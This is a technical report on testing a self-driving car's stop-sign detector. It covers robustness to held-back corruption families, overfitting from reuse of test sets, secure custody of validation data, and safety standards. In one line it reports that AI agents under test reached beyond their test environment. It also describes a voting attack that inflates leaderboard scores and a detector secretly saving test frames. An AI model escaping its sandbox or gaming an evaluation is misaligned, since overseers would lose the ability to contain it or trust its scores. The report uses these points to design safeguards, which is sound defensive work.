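Training on more kinds of distortion didn't solve the problem. Geirhos and colleagues trained two more networks on every distortion except one of the two noises. Both networks did well on all eight distortions in their training data but scored only about 11–14% on the noise that was left out. A network trained on that noise scored above 70%.

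Rusak, Schott and colleagues got more encouraging results in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020). They added Gaussian noise to half of the images in each training batch and carefully tuned its strength. The resulting ResNet-50 beat almost all earlier methods on ImageNet-C. They then trained a second network to generate the noise that caused the most errors in the first, which improved the results further, including on corruptions other than noise. They point out that Geirhos and colleagues had used far stronger noise.

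Gaussian noise is one of ImageNet-C's test types, and Rusak and colleagues chose noise strengths based on those in the benchmark. The gains on blur, weather and digital corruptions are therefore better evidence of robustness to unseen corruptions than the gains on noise. Training on one kind of corruption can help with another, but it doesn't always.

### Why some training carries over

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) found in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that similarity explains much of the difference. They studied data augmentation, in which developers randomly alter training images. In one experiment, networks trained on shifted or rotated images did better on motion blur, although none had trained on blur. The training program sometimes overlaid several shifted copies of a picture, which looks like a blur. Changing the colours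 of the training images did not improve performance on motion blur.

They then built a new set of corruptions. They wrote 30, selected the ten least similar to ImageNet-C as a group, and adjusted their severity so that a network with ordinary training made about as many errors on the new set as on the old one. These are some of the error rates:

| Training method | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar corruptions |
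|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of an image, lowered the error rate by 8.8 points on ImageNet-C but by only 1.1 points on the new corruptions. AugMix, which mixes several altered copies of an image, looked equally good on ImageNet-C but kept more of its advantage on the new corruptions. Several networks whose robustness came mainly from other things, such as their design or more training data, showed no consistent drop, so the new corruptions were probably not harder in general.

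Mintun and colleagues conclude that researchers need a held-out set of corruption types, just as they need held-out images. They consider ImageNet-C's four extra types too similar to the other 15 to serve this purpose. For example, someone who tunes a network on speckle noise and then tests it on Gaussian noise is still testing it on a similar corruption.

### Networks trained on web images

Web images used to train a network probably already include many kinds of corruption. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched the LAION collection for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found photographs with similar noise, blur, weather and compression. A web-trained model may therefore do well on ImageNet-C because it was trained on similar corruptions.

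They designed six distortions that should be rare even on the web:

- mosaics built from other pictures
- horizontal strips that have slipped sideways, with shifted colours
- bent vertical lines
- overlapping geometric shapes
- pasted image patches
- a checkerboard of light and dark squares

Li and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence that the new distortions are less familiar than the old corruptions. They could easily find web images like those in ImageNet-C. Models also did worse on the new distortions. Finally, using features from a CLIP network, they found that LAION was further from the new images (a distance of about 70) than from ImageNet-C (about 40). The models' worse performance is the weakest evidence, because Li and colleagues had set the highest strength of each distortion so that either people or one of the models could only guess.

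Li and colleagues also retrained a large web-trained network on more than 336,000 images with the six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 24.6% to 67.4% on pasted patches and from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics, while its accuracy on clean images hardly changed. They wanted to show that the damaged pictures still contained enough information to recognise the objects. The experiment also indicates roughly how much a score can depend on whether a network has trained on the kind of damage in the test.

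Few of these distortions look like camera faults, although the slipped strips could resemble the effects of a bad data link. To test a car, testers would need kinds of damage that a camera could plausibly produce but that people seldom post online, such as a frame whose rows arrive in the wrong order. They also need to ask what data the developers' network was pretrained on, since the developers' list of augmentations won't include everything the detector has seen.

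### Training against one attack and facing another

Resistance is also often specific to one kind of attack. According to Rusak and colleagues, Tramèr and Boneh proved in 2019 that, for a simple classification task, resistance to small changes in every pixel does not carry over to attacks that limit the total change instead, or to rotations and shifts of the image, and that the reverse is also true. Engstrom and colleagues found that training against small pixel changes did not help a network withstand rotations and shifts.

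Two attacks of the same total size can look very different. Changing all 150,528 colour values in a 224 × 224 image by 4 levels makes a total change of about 602,000 levels, which a person would hardly notice. Concentrated in one place, about the same total could turn a black square of 28 × 28 pixels white. Training a network to ignore faint changes across the whole image gives it no examples of bright squares.

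The method and size of the attack matter too. Mądry and colleagues found that training against the one-step attack may give no resistance to PGD. In the CIFAR-100 test described earlier, accuracy fell steeply as the allowed change grew. Larger changes are harder for any network, so not all of that fall is a failure to generalise, but a network that passes at one attack size may still fail at a larger one.

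Researchers disagree about whether training against attacks also helps with ordinary corruptions. Rusak and colleagues cite a study by Kang and others in which it helped with elastic distortion and JPEG compression on 100 ImageNet classes. When Rusak and colleagues tested all 1,000 classes, they found slight losses on those two corruptions and severe losses on some others. But Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a defence attackers had already defeated made a network's answers change 41% less often under small everyday disturbances. Testers therefore can't use results on attacks to predict results on corruptions, and should hold back families of both.

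### Known faults belong in training

If a kind of fault is held back from training, the detector won't have learned to handle it. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes data augmentation as consistently improving robustness to corruptions. If a carmaker knows that stones crack lenses, it should train its detector on cracked lenses, because leaving them out would make the car more dangerous, even though it would make the test more informative.

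Hendrycks and Dietterich can discourage training on their corruptions because they want to compare research methods, and no passenger's safety depends on ImageNet-C. Safety testers need to know how well the detector handles expected faults, which it should have trained on, and how it might react to a fault nobody has prepared it for. One set of images can't measure both, so testers need two groups of case types.

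### Shared and held-back families

For the stop-sign detector, testers could sort case types into families and divide them like this:

| Family | Status | What the developers get | What the testers use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cracked lens | Shared | Program that draws cracks | New crack shapes and strengths on new roads |
| Dead pixels and columns | Shared | Program that alters raw sensor data | New positions and sizes on new roads |
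| Small digital changes | Shared | PGD code and the allowed change | Fresh attacks on new frames, including other methods |
| Stickers on signs | Shared | 20 designs | New designs |
| Reflections inside the lens | Held back | Nothing | Several strengths on new roads |
| Rows in the wrong order | Held back | Nothing | Several patterns on new roads |
| Light projected onto a sign | Held back | Nothing | Several designs on new signs |

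Testers should share any family that is both likely and dangerous. The best faults to hold back are rare ones and those that another part of the car also guards against. For example, row numbers in the data link could expose rows that arrive out of order, even if the detector has never trained on that fault.

In the shared families, the damage should vary in strength as well as shape. *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2021) warns that networks can memorise noise of one fixed strength and then do badly on other noise. Rusak and colleagues got their best results with a single fixed strength, so varying it in training isn't always better. Testing a detector at new strengths shows whether it has this memorisation problem.

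A harder family can look like a less familiar one, so testers also need a way to make the two groups comparable. They can copy Mintun and colleagues by training a reference detector only on clean images, and adjusting the strength of the damage until it misses the same share of signs in each group. Two candidates might then score as follows:

| Detector | Missed signs, shared families | Missed signs, held-back families | All cases |
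|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Candidate A | 5% | 25% | 15% |
| Candidate B | 9% | 21% | 15% |

A and B have the same pooled score, but A is better at the faults its developers expected and B at the rest. A cut its misses by 25 points in the shared families but by only 5 in the others, which means little of what it learned carried over. If the shared requirement allows at most 6% of signs to be missed, only A passes. Testers should also report each held-back family separately, because an average miss rate of 25% could mean 5% in two families and 65% in the third.

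The detector's monitor also needs to be tested on kinds of fault held back from its training. Stopping safely is often an acceptable response to a strange fault, but a monitor trained on known faults may miss a new one.

When a detector fails on a held-back family, its developers will want to train on it, and they should. The family then becomes shared, and testers have to replace it with another.

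Some products may have no family that testers can safely leave out of training. The developers can then train extra copies of the detector, each without one family, and the testers can run each copy on the family it missed. Geirhos and colleagues used this design with their two noises. The finished detector still trains on every family. The drawbacks are that the results describe the training method, not the finished detector, and that each extra copy takes another full training run.

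### Deciding whether two families differ

Holding back a family of corruptions or attacks is useless if the training or test data contains the same family under another name. To check for this, testers can compare families by cause, appearance or effect on a network.

A corruption's cause is the easiest thing to record, but different causes can produce the same image. For example, a detector trained on repeated frames from a frozen sensor has in effect been trained on a stalled data link too. The software that applies a corruption can also mislead. Mintun and colleagues found that frosted-glass blur behaved more like noise than blur, probably because it shuffles nearby pixels.

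Testers can catch some of these cases by appearance, but networks process images differently from people. The two noises in Geirhos and colleagues' study looked alike, but training a network on one did not help it with the other. Testers who relied on appearance would have put both in one family and missed this weakness.

Mintun and colleagues measured the difference with a network trained on almost unaltered images. They ran each picture through it before and after a change t, and recorded how far the change moved the picture's features:

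f(t) = average over many pictures x of [features of t(x) − features of x].

They then measured the distance from the test corruption's average f to the average f of the closest augmentation in a large random sample from the training scheme. Suppose the features are two numbers, the test corruption is at (3, 1), and three training augmentations are at (0, 8), (3, 2) and (9, 8). The augmentations average (4, 6), which is 5.1 away from the corruption, but the nearest one is only 1 away. The nearest one matters more, because a network can learn from rare examples. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, errors on impulse noise stayed low until impulse noise made up almost none of the mixture.

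Across 512 combinations of augmentations, a smaller distance went with fewer errors for most corruptions. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match, was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruption types in the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark. The measure did poorly on brightness. It also placed one of the new noises far from impulse noise, although the two work in much the same way and all the training methods in the study reduced errors on it.

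A more direct check is to train a small detector on one family and test it on the other. If this reduces misses on the second family nearly as much as training on that family would, the two belong together. Testers who can't run this check on every pair can use feature distance to find pairs that may belong together and check only those. In doubtful cases, treating two families as one is safer, because a mistaken split makes the detector seem better prepared for new faults than it is.

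The developers' ordinary augmentations need checking too. Randomly blanking out rectangles during training, for example, may already have prepared the detector for frames with missing blocks, even if nobody on the team thought of it as fault training.

### What a pass says about unknown faults

Suppose the detector passes on five held-back families. More images in each family make the estimate of that family's miss rate more precise, but for a claim about new kinds of fault, the sample size is still five. Even if the five were a random sample of every kind of fault that could occur, testers using the zero-failure formula could conclude with 95% confidence only that the detector fails on at most 45% of kinds. To reduce that limit to 5%, they would need 59 families without a failure.

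The families are not a random sample of possible faults either, because people had to think of them. A fault that nobody has imagined may differ from all of them in ways that those people did not consider. No number of held-back families can therefore give a failure rate for unknown faults.

Including or leaving out a few families can also change which method looks best. In experiments by Mintun and colleagues, AutoAugment's error rate on the ten new corruptions was 2.0 points lower than that of ordinary training, but only 0.1 points lower when two of the ten were left out.

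A pass supports the narrower claim that the detector's robustness extends beyond the kinds of damage it was trained on. This makes it more plausible that the detector will cope with an unforeseen fault, especially one that resembles something in its training. Mintun and colleagues found that broad augmentation methods tended to keep more of their benefit on unfamiliar corruptions, probably because a wide range of training changes is more likely to include something similar to a new corruption. Developers can therefore prepare for unknown faults by training on many different known ones, while testers hold back a few families of corruption to check whether this worked.

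## Controlling who sees the set and how often it is used

Developers can learn about a safety validation set without anyone copying a file from it. Suppose testers report that a detector missed 6.1% of the signs. The developers adjust the training, and the miss rate falls to 5.9%, so they keep the adjustment. The next adjustment raises it to 6.3%, so they undo it. Some of these differences are due to chance, and after a few hundred rounds the detector may contain many adjustments that happen to suit these images. Repeated testing of this kind is called adaptive reuse, because each new version depends on earlier results.

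### How far repeated use can distort a score

Suppose a set has n cases and the testers use it to measure the error rates of k models. If the developers choose all k models before seeing any results, the largest gap between a measured rate and the true one is roughly √(log k / n). If they choose each model in reply to earlier results, the gap can grow as √(k / n). With n = 10,000 and k = 1,000, these are

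√(ln 1,000 / 10,000) ≈ 0.026 and √(1,000 / 10,000) ≈ 0.32.

Both figures leave out constant factors, but the difference is large.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that produces the faster growth. The attacker submits k random lists of yes-or-no answers, keeps the lists that score at least 50%, and takes a majority vote of those lists on each case. The kept lists are right slightly more often than chance on this set, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With 1,000 submitted lists and 10,000 cases, the kept lists are right about 50.4% of the time, and the vote is right about 57% of the time on this set but only half the time on new cases.

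Honest developers can mislead themselves in a similar way. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-back ones, each with 10,000 measurements. The labels were random, so no classifier could be right more than half the time on new data. The analyst looked for measurements that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and combined 500 of them into a simple vote. The vote scored over 63% on the held-back examples because the analyst had used those examples to choose the measurements.

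### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which answers the developers' questions so that they never use the held-back data directly. The testers set a threshold, such as 4 percentage points, and a budget. For each model, the algorithm follows these steps:

1. Calculate the model's score on the training data and on the held-back data.
2. Compare the gap between the two scores with the threshold, after adding some random noise to the threshold.
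3. If the gap is smaller, return the training score.
4. If the gap is larger, return the held-back score with some noise added, and reduce the budget by one.
5. Stop answering when the budget reaches zero.

Suppose a detector finds 96% of the signs in the training data and 94% in the held-back data. The developers receive 96%, so they learn only that the two scores are close. If a later version finds 99% and 91%, they might receive 91.4%, and a budget of 10 falls to 9.

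In the simulation, Thresholdout prevented the analyst from overfitting to the held-back data. When 20 of the measurements were related to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

In theory, the algorithm can answer a huge number of questions if few of the models overfit, but the guarantee needs far more data than the simulation used. For 1,000 models, a budget of 10 and errors of at most 4 points with 95% confidence, the constants in the proof require about 108 million cases. Dwork and colleagues used less cautious settings in their simulation and say the proof's settings are not meant for direct use.

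Thresholdout is also poorly suited to a safety validation set, which deliberately differs from the training data. A detector might find 96% of signs in ordinary training images and 80% in images taken through cracked lenses without having overfitted, and every gap like this would use up some of the budget. However, the proof works with any estimate in place of the training score. Developers could submit a forecast for each case type, and the testers could use a one-sided version of the algorithm that reacts only when the forecast is too optimistic.

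The same paper describes a simpler method, SparseValidate, which returns only yes or no and limits how often it reports a failure. Its guarantee depends on how many sequences of answers the developers could have received. If testers say only "pass" or "fail" and the developers stop at the first pass, the only possible sequence before the tenth attempt is nine fails. The developers therefore can't use the answers to tailor their changes to these images, and the ten attempts count as questions fixed in advance.

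A bad detector still has ten chances to pass by luck. To rule out a 5% failure rate with no failures allowed, testers can divide the permitted 5% chance of error among the ten attempts, which raises the number of cases needed from 59 to 104. If they instead reported a score with 10,000 possible values after each attempt, the first nine scores could form 10³⁶ different sequences.

### The Ladder

Competition hosts have to publish a ranking, so they can't just answer "pass" or "fail". Blum and Hardt's algorithm, the Ladder, publishes a new error rate only if it is lower than the best published rate by more than a step size chosen by the host. The algorithm rounds the new rate to the nearest step before publishing it. If the improvement is too small, the algorithm repeats the old rate.

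With a step of 1 percentage point, four submissions might go like this:

| Measured error rate | Published error rate |
|---|---|
| 8.3% | 8% |
| 7.6% | 8% |
| 6.7% | 7% |
| 6.4% | 7% |

The participant never learns that the second submission beat the first, so they can't build on a difference that may be due to luck. The published rate can improve at most about 100 times, regardless of the number of submissions. Blum and Hardt prove that the error in the best published score grows at most as the cube root of log(kn)/n. For n = 10,000, that is about 0.12 with 1,000 submissions and 0.13 with a million, again ignoring constants.

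The Ladder also has a version that needs no chosen step. It publishes an improvement over the previous best submission only if the improvement is larger than the standard error of the difference between the two. In a test on 4,000 hidden labels, the voting attack strongly distorted the scores under the usual system at Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, but barely affected the Ladder's. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle had.

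*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness in the Ladder that leads to severe overfitting in small samples. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of cases needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. If five teams at one carmaker submit separately and share their results, the testers may need five times as many cases.

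Safety testers also report results for each condition, which reveals more about the test set than a single score does. A new detector seldom sets a record overall, but it may often set one for at least one fault. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) studies benchmarks with several criteria, where participants can ask for the best score so far under any weighting of those criteria. In the worst case, every submission then leaks information about the test set, so publishing only improvements no longer gives the same protection.

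Another drawback of the Ladder for safety testing is that it reports the old best score when a detector gets worse. This is harmless in a competition, where only a team's best entry counts, but a safety tester needs to know if the latest version misses more signs. The Ladder therefore suits developers' internal test data better than a safety validation set.

### What happened to heavily used test sets

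Researchers have reused some test sets for years with much less damage than the theory allows. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) closely followed the original procedures to build new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Model accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet images.

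On CIFAR-10, newer models lost less accuracy. The best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a much weaker one fell from 88.5% to 77.5%. If overfitting to the old images had caused these drops, the newest models should have lost the most, since their developers had years of earlier results to learn from. The ranking of the models hardly changed on either dataset. Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder, and they reproduced the original ImageNet scores almost exactly using only the easiest images they had collected.

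Kaggle offers a cleaner comparison because it usually splits a single test set at random into public and private parts. Participants see their public scores during a competition, and their private scores decide the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) examined 120 competitions and found little overfitting to the public part, even in one with more than 35,000 submissions. Among the top tenth of submissions, the effect was typically less than one percentage point of accuracy. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also found that public and private scores generally rise together, although both can vary considerably.

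Blum and Hardt suggest one possible explanation, that people who react only to clear improvements are in effect following the Ladder. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) offers another, that many models are alike. If two detectors miss the same signs, testing the second reveals little that testing the first did not. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), which studies AI agents that do machine-learning research, starts from the idea that a short description can specify only a limited number of models, which leaves less room to fit a test set by luck.

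Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, prove that the worst-case error from reusing a test set is smaller when there are many possible answers, or classes. Ignoring constants, their formula gives an error of about 0.10 for 10,000 cases, 1,000 submissions and 1,000 classes, compared with 0.32 for two classes.

### Why safety testing may be different

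Much of this protection is weaker in safety testing. The question of whether a stop sign is present has only two answers, so the advantage of having many classes disappears. A safety validation set may have only 59 or 158 cases for each fault, whereas Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 as a reasonable minimum to guard against this kind of overfitting. Their exceptions included a competition with only 90 public test cases and another with about 4,000 cases from seven people. A set of thousands of frames from a few drives would resemble the second competition.

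Results from small datasets support the concern. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) cites a study in which performance often dropped between the tuning data and the final test, especially in datasets of about 1,000 examples or fewer. *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (2026) follows one competition entry scored on 103 frames. Design choices that improved the public score by more than about 0.01 tended to also help on the private frames, but smaller improvements did not. A safeguard the entrants built from the same public frames didn't prevent this.

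Heavy tuning to a public score can also hurt a team's final result in a larger competition. In a Kaggle contest on detecting the Higgs boson, which had nearly 2,000 participants, the team that led the public ranking finished eighth on the private data. The team said it had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, according to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020). Developers with a release deadline have a similar incentive, and they may be able to request more information than a score.

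An effect that is small in a competition can change the result of a safety test. If a detector may miss at most 1% of signs but actually misses 1.8%, a measurement error of one percentage point in its favour is enough for it to pass. Roelofs and colleagues question whether limits on reuse make machine learning more reliable, and they may be right about comparing research models. In safety testing, however, a limit on reuse is a small burden compared with the harm of approving a bad detector.

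### Keeping the set out of reach

The people who hold the set should not work on the model or report to the manager responsible for releasing it. Hawkins and colleagues require a verification log that includes the steps taken to keep the data from the developers. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes tuning on test data as common, so testers shouldn't assume that developers will avoid it without being told to.

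Kaggle usually gives participants the test images and hides only the labels, which would let developers study the images or label them by hand. For a safety validation set, it is better for developers to submit a finished program, which the testers run on a computer with no network connection. The testers return the agreed results, then wipe the computer in case the detector includes code that saves difficult frames for later training. Error messages and log files can also contain parts of images, so the testers should check them before passing them on. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that AI agents under test had reached beyond their test environment, so the isolation must also contain the system being tested.

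Between runs, testers can keep the images encrypted and split the key between two people, so that neither can open the set alone. Backups need the same protection, as do any copies held by a company that labelled the images.

File hashes can show later that nobody has changed the set. The testers calculate a hash for every image and label file, list the hashes, and calculate a final hash from the list. They publish only the final hash, before testing begins. Anyone who later receives the files can repeat the calculation and will get a different result if someone has removed a difficult case or corrected a label. The testers should not publish the whole list if the set includes public images, because developers could hash public images and see which ones match. The testers should also hash the submitted model, so that nobody can release a different version under the same name undetected.

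Testers need an access log to know how often the developers have used the set. Each entry should record who opened the set, which model they ran and exactly what they told the developers. Trial runs and runs whose results the developers decided to ignore also count as uses, because the developers learned from them too.

The limit on runs should be set before the first run. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) gives the example of ARC Prize, a competition in which AI systems solve abstract puzzles. By 2024, the organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks and acknowledged the risk of overfitting. With n = 100 tasks and k = 10,000 scores, even the formula for questions fixed in advance gives an error of about 0.30.

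A reserve set, which nobody uses until the release decision, can reveal overfitting to the set in regular use. If a detector misses 2% of signs in the regular set and 6% in a reserve made in the same way, and chance can't explain the gap, the testers should rely on the reserve result. However, holding back a reserve leaves fewer cases in each set. If a detector handles 600 independent approaches to a stop sign without a failure, testers can claim with 95% confidence that it fails on less than 0.5% of them. If they divide the approaches into three sets of 200, a perfect result on one set only lets them claim a failure rate below 1.5%. They have to divide the data by drive and place, as they did when separating it from the training data. The muscle ultrasound paper likewise advises organisers to split a benchmark by recording and to report an estimate of the noise in its scores.

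Once developers have seen a case, the testers should retire it from the set and record the date. Sometimes a whole dataset needs to be retired. For example, OpenAI recommended a replacement for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026.

### When a model fails

When a detector fails the test, its developers need to know why, because they can't repair a weakness they don't know about, and a vague answer could leave it in place. Paterson and colleagues expect engineers to analyse the conditions in which a model broke its requirements, then revise the requirements if necessary and gather more data. But if the developers see the failed images, they can make the detector pass those cases without repairing the underlying weakness.

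One way to compare the options is to count the possible sequences of answers, as in SparseValidate. The table is for developers who get four attempts and stop at the first pass. The last column gives the number of cases needed to rule out a 5% failure rate with 95% confidence when no failures are allowed.

| What testers reveal after each failure | Possible sequences before the fourth attempt | Cases needed |
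|---|---|---|
| Only that the detector failed | 1 | 86 |
| Which of 164 fault settings was worst | About 4.4 million | 357 |
| A score with 10,000 possible values | 10¹² | 598 |
| The failed images | Practically unlimited | New cases needed |

These are worst-case numbers, and developers who use the answers sensibly will do much less damage. Still, telling developers which fault setting is worst does less damage than giving them a precise score, and it is far more useful to them.

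If testers reveal nothing, the set stays useful longest, but the developers have to guess what to fix. They may spend months improving how the detector performs in fog when the problem is a cracked lens. This option makes most sense for a final check on a reserve set, after the developers have had detailed results from other data.

Telling the developers only the type of failure is usually the best compromise. The testers might say that the detector misses signs when a crack in the lens blurs them, without revealing which junctions or crack shapes they used. The developers can then make their own cracked-lens images and look for the cause.

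Sometimes a description is not enough and the developers need to examine images, for example when nobody can explain why the detector fails on a particular combination. The testers then have to replace whatever they release, along with other frames from the same places. Replacing only the failures would make the set too easy. Suppose a detector fails on 15 of 300 cases, or 5%, and the testers release those 15 and replace them with 15 new cases of the same type. The same detector will fail on about 5% of the new cases, or less than one, and will still pass the other 285. Its measured failure rate drops to about 0.25% even though the detector has not improved. To avoid this, testers can replace all 300 cases or release a random sample that includes successes.

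The replacements may also differ in difficulty. Recht and colleagues followed the original procedures closely and still got harder images. Testers can run several older detectors on both the old and new cases. A large difference in scores between the two sets suggests that they are not equivalent.

It is often easier to leave the set alone and make extra examples for the developers. The testers could apply new cracks to recordings from other roads, run the detector on the results, and hand over some of the images it fails on, with their labels. The developers then have images to study but learn little about the set beyond the failure type.

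If the failing detector is already in cars on the road, the testers should release whatever helps fix it fastest, including the original images. They can build another set afterwards.

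## What standards require and what published assurance cases have done

A company that hides its safety validation set from its developers, fills it with faults and attacks, and counts every use does more than most rules require. The main standards and laws cover parts of this work, and few of them are binding. Published assurance cases are rare, and they leave out much of what the guidance recommends.

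### ISO 26262 and trained networks

ISO 26262, the carmakers' standard on malfunctions, assumes that people write software from a specification. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) checked whether each requirement in the standard's part on software development still made sense for a trained model. To make development more rigorous as the risk rises, the standard recommends more of its 83 methods, such as inspections and types of test. It doesn't set a permitted error rate for software.

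A network that recognises pedestrians causes two problems for this approach. Nobody can write a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like, and nobody can read the trained network to check its logic. To measure the effect, Salay and Czarnecki gave each method a weight of 1 if the standard recommends it and 2 if it highly recommends it, then calculated what share of the total weight was still usable. If a group has methods with weights of 2, 2 and 1, and one of the heavier ones stops working, the score is 3/5, or 60%. They averaged the results over the standard's four risk levels:

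| Situation | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No complete specification, but people can read the software | 50% | 52% |
| Complete specification, but people can't read the software | 26% | 97% |

Testing remains much more usable than verification when people can't read the software, so the safety argument for a neural network has to rely more on test data than the argument for an ordinary program does. Salay and Czarnecki proposed new requirements to fill the gaps, including requirements for collecting and checking datasets and for the validation and testing procedure.

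### Road vehicles

ISO/PAS 8800 now covers datasets directly. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) lists nine properties that a dataset should have under the specification, including accuracy, traceability and independence. Independence means preventing leakage, for example by not splitting consecutive video frames between training and test data.

Completeness, another of the nine, includes coverage of "plausible data perturbations". Testers could cite this to include images from a cracked lens or with a lost row of pixels, but a company could also read it as requiring only some noise and a few changes in brightness.

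ISO 21448, the standard on performance limits, sets high-level requirements for a safety case and leaves each company to decide how to collect the evidence, as *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) explains. Engineers first test the hazardous scenarios they know about, then search for unknown ones and estimate how likely the remaining ones are to cause harm. The standard covers foreseeable misuse but excludes deliberate attacks.

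Both documents are voluntary, although a carmaker can require its suppliers to follow them.

### Aviation

Certification of ordinary aircraft software already covers upstream failures. According to Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, engineers examine equipment failures, invalid inputs and degraded sensor data to confirm that a system keeps operating safely. Doing the same for a trained model is difficult.

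In concept papers published since 2021, the EU's aviation regulator, EASA, asks applicants to divide their data into separate and independent training, validation and test sets, and to check how a model behaves in adverse conditions. EASA proposed its first AI rules in November 2025 and took comments until March 2026. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* on 10 September that the industry was still waiting for the agency's responses to those comments, and that a second proposal would follow.

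Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, are writing a joint standard (ARP6983 at SAE, ED-324 at EUROCAE) that companies could use to show compliance. Their 2025 presentation to the US aviation regulator, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, describes the seventh draft. The draft covers only supervised models that stop learning before they enter service. Companies can't use it for functions above development assurance level C, meaning those whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic.

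The first edition also excludes information security, and therefore attacks. The draft treats sensor and data link failures as random hardware failures, which engineers handle as they would for any other equipment. That approach doesn't show how the network responds to a faulty image.

The standard is late. SAE's first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited more from August to mid-September 2025. The committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's status page for the working group, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. A separate report on information security has the same target date.

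### Medical devices and the EU AI Act

In its 2025 draft guidance, mentioned earlier, the FDA asks companies to explain how they kept test data independent of development data. The principles for good machine-learning practice that it published with the Canadian and British regulators in 2021 say that this independence should take account of patients, sites and how the data was acquired. The draft guidance also lists inputs crafted to deceive a model as a security threat. FDA guidance isn't binding, even when final, but a company that needs the agency's permission to sell a device has a strong reason to follow it.

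Article 10 of the EU AI Act legally requires training, validation and testing data for high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The Act defines testing data as data for an independent evaluation, and uses "validation data" in the machine-learning sense of data for tuning. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings. It also calls for measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate".

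These duties don't apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Even then, Articles 10 and 15 won't apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own safety laws. EU lawmakers must instead take the Act's requirements into account when they write new rules under those laws.

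### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Separate data | Independent custody | Fault cases | Adversarial cases | Binding in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Yes | Not part of its independence property | Plausible perturbations | Not among its dataset properties | No |
| ISO 21448 | Left to the company | Left to the company | No, malfunctions come under ISO 26262 | No, excludes attacks | No |
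| EASA's concept papers | Yes | Scaled to the risk | Adverse conditions | Treated as a security risk | No, first rules proposed |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Still in draft | Still in draft | Sensors treated as random hardware | No, outside the first edition | No, unpublished |
| FDA guidance | Yes, by patient and site | No named custodian | Part of general risk management | Named as a security threat | No |
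| EU AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | Yes, for testing data | No | Resilience to faults | Yes, where appropriate | In force, but these duties start in 2027 and 2028 |

The clearest gap is that the instruments in the table mostly cover separating the data, and cover less fully who may look at it. A team could keep its test images in a separate folder, open them every week, and still claim that its training and test sets had no images in common. Under AMLAS, which is also voluntary, people other than the developers hold the verification data and keep it from them.

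Teams can also miss cases that span more than one standard or process, such as the cracked lens, which involves both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. In aviation, the model, the sensor hardware and information security each have their own process, and none clearly assigns responsibility for testing a network under attack through a failing data link.

Article 15, the only binding text, is among the least specific. It doesn't set the number of faults to test, their strength or a passing score, and the voluntary documents don't set these for companies either.

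### SMIRK

Borg and colleagues published the code, data and full safety case for SMIRK, a system that brakes for pedestrians. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and they warn against using it in a real vehicle. They followed AMLAS and describe their work as the first comprehensive use of the method by anyone other than its developers.

When the radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a network called YOLOv5 looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. A second network, the "safety cage", compresses the part of the image around the detected object and then rebuilds it. If the rebuilt version differs too much from the original, the object is probably unlike anything in the training data, and SMIRK doesn't brake. This check is meant to prevent "ghost braking", in which the car brakes hard for something like a traffic cone.

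The operational domain is deliberately limited to a rural road in clear daylight, with clean sensors, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright.

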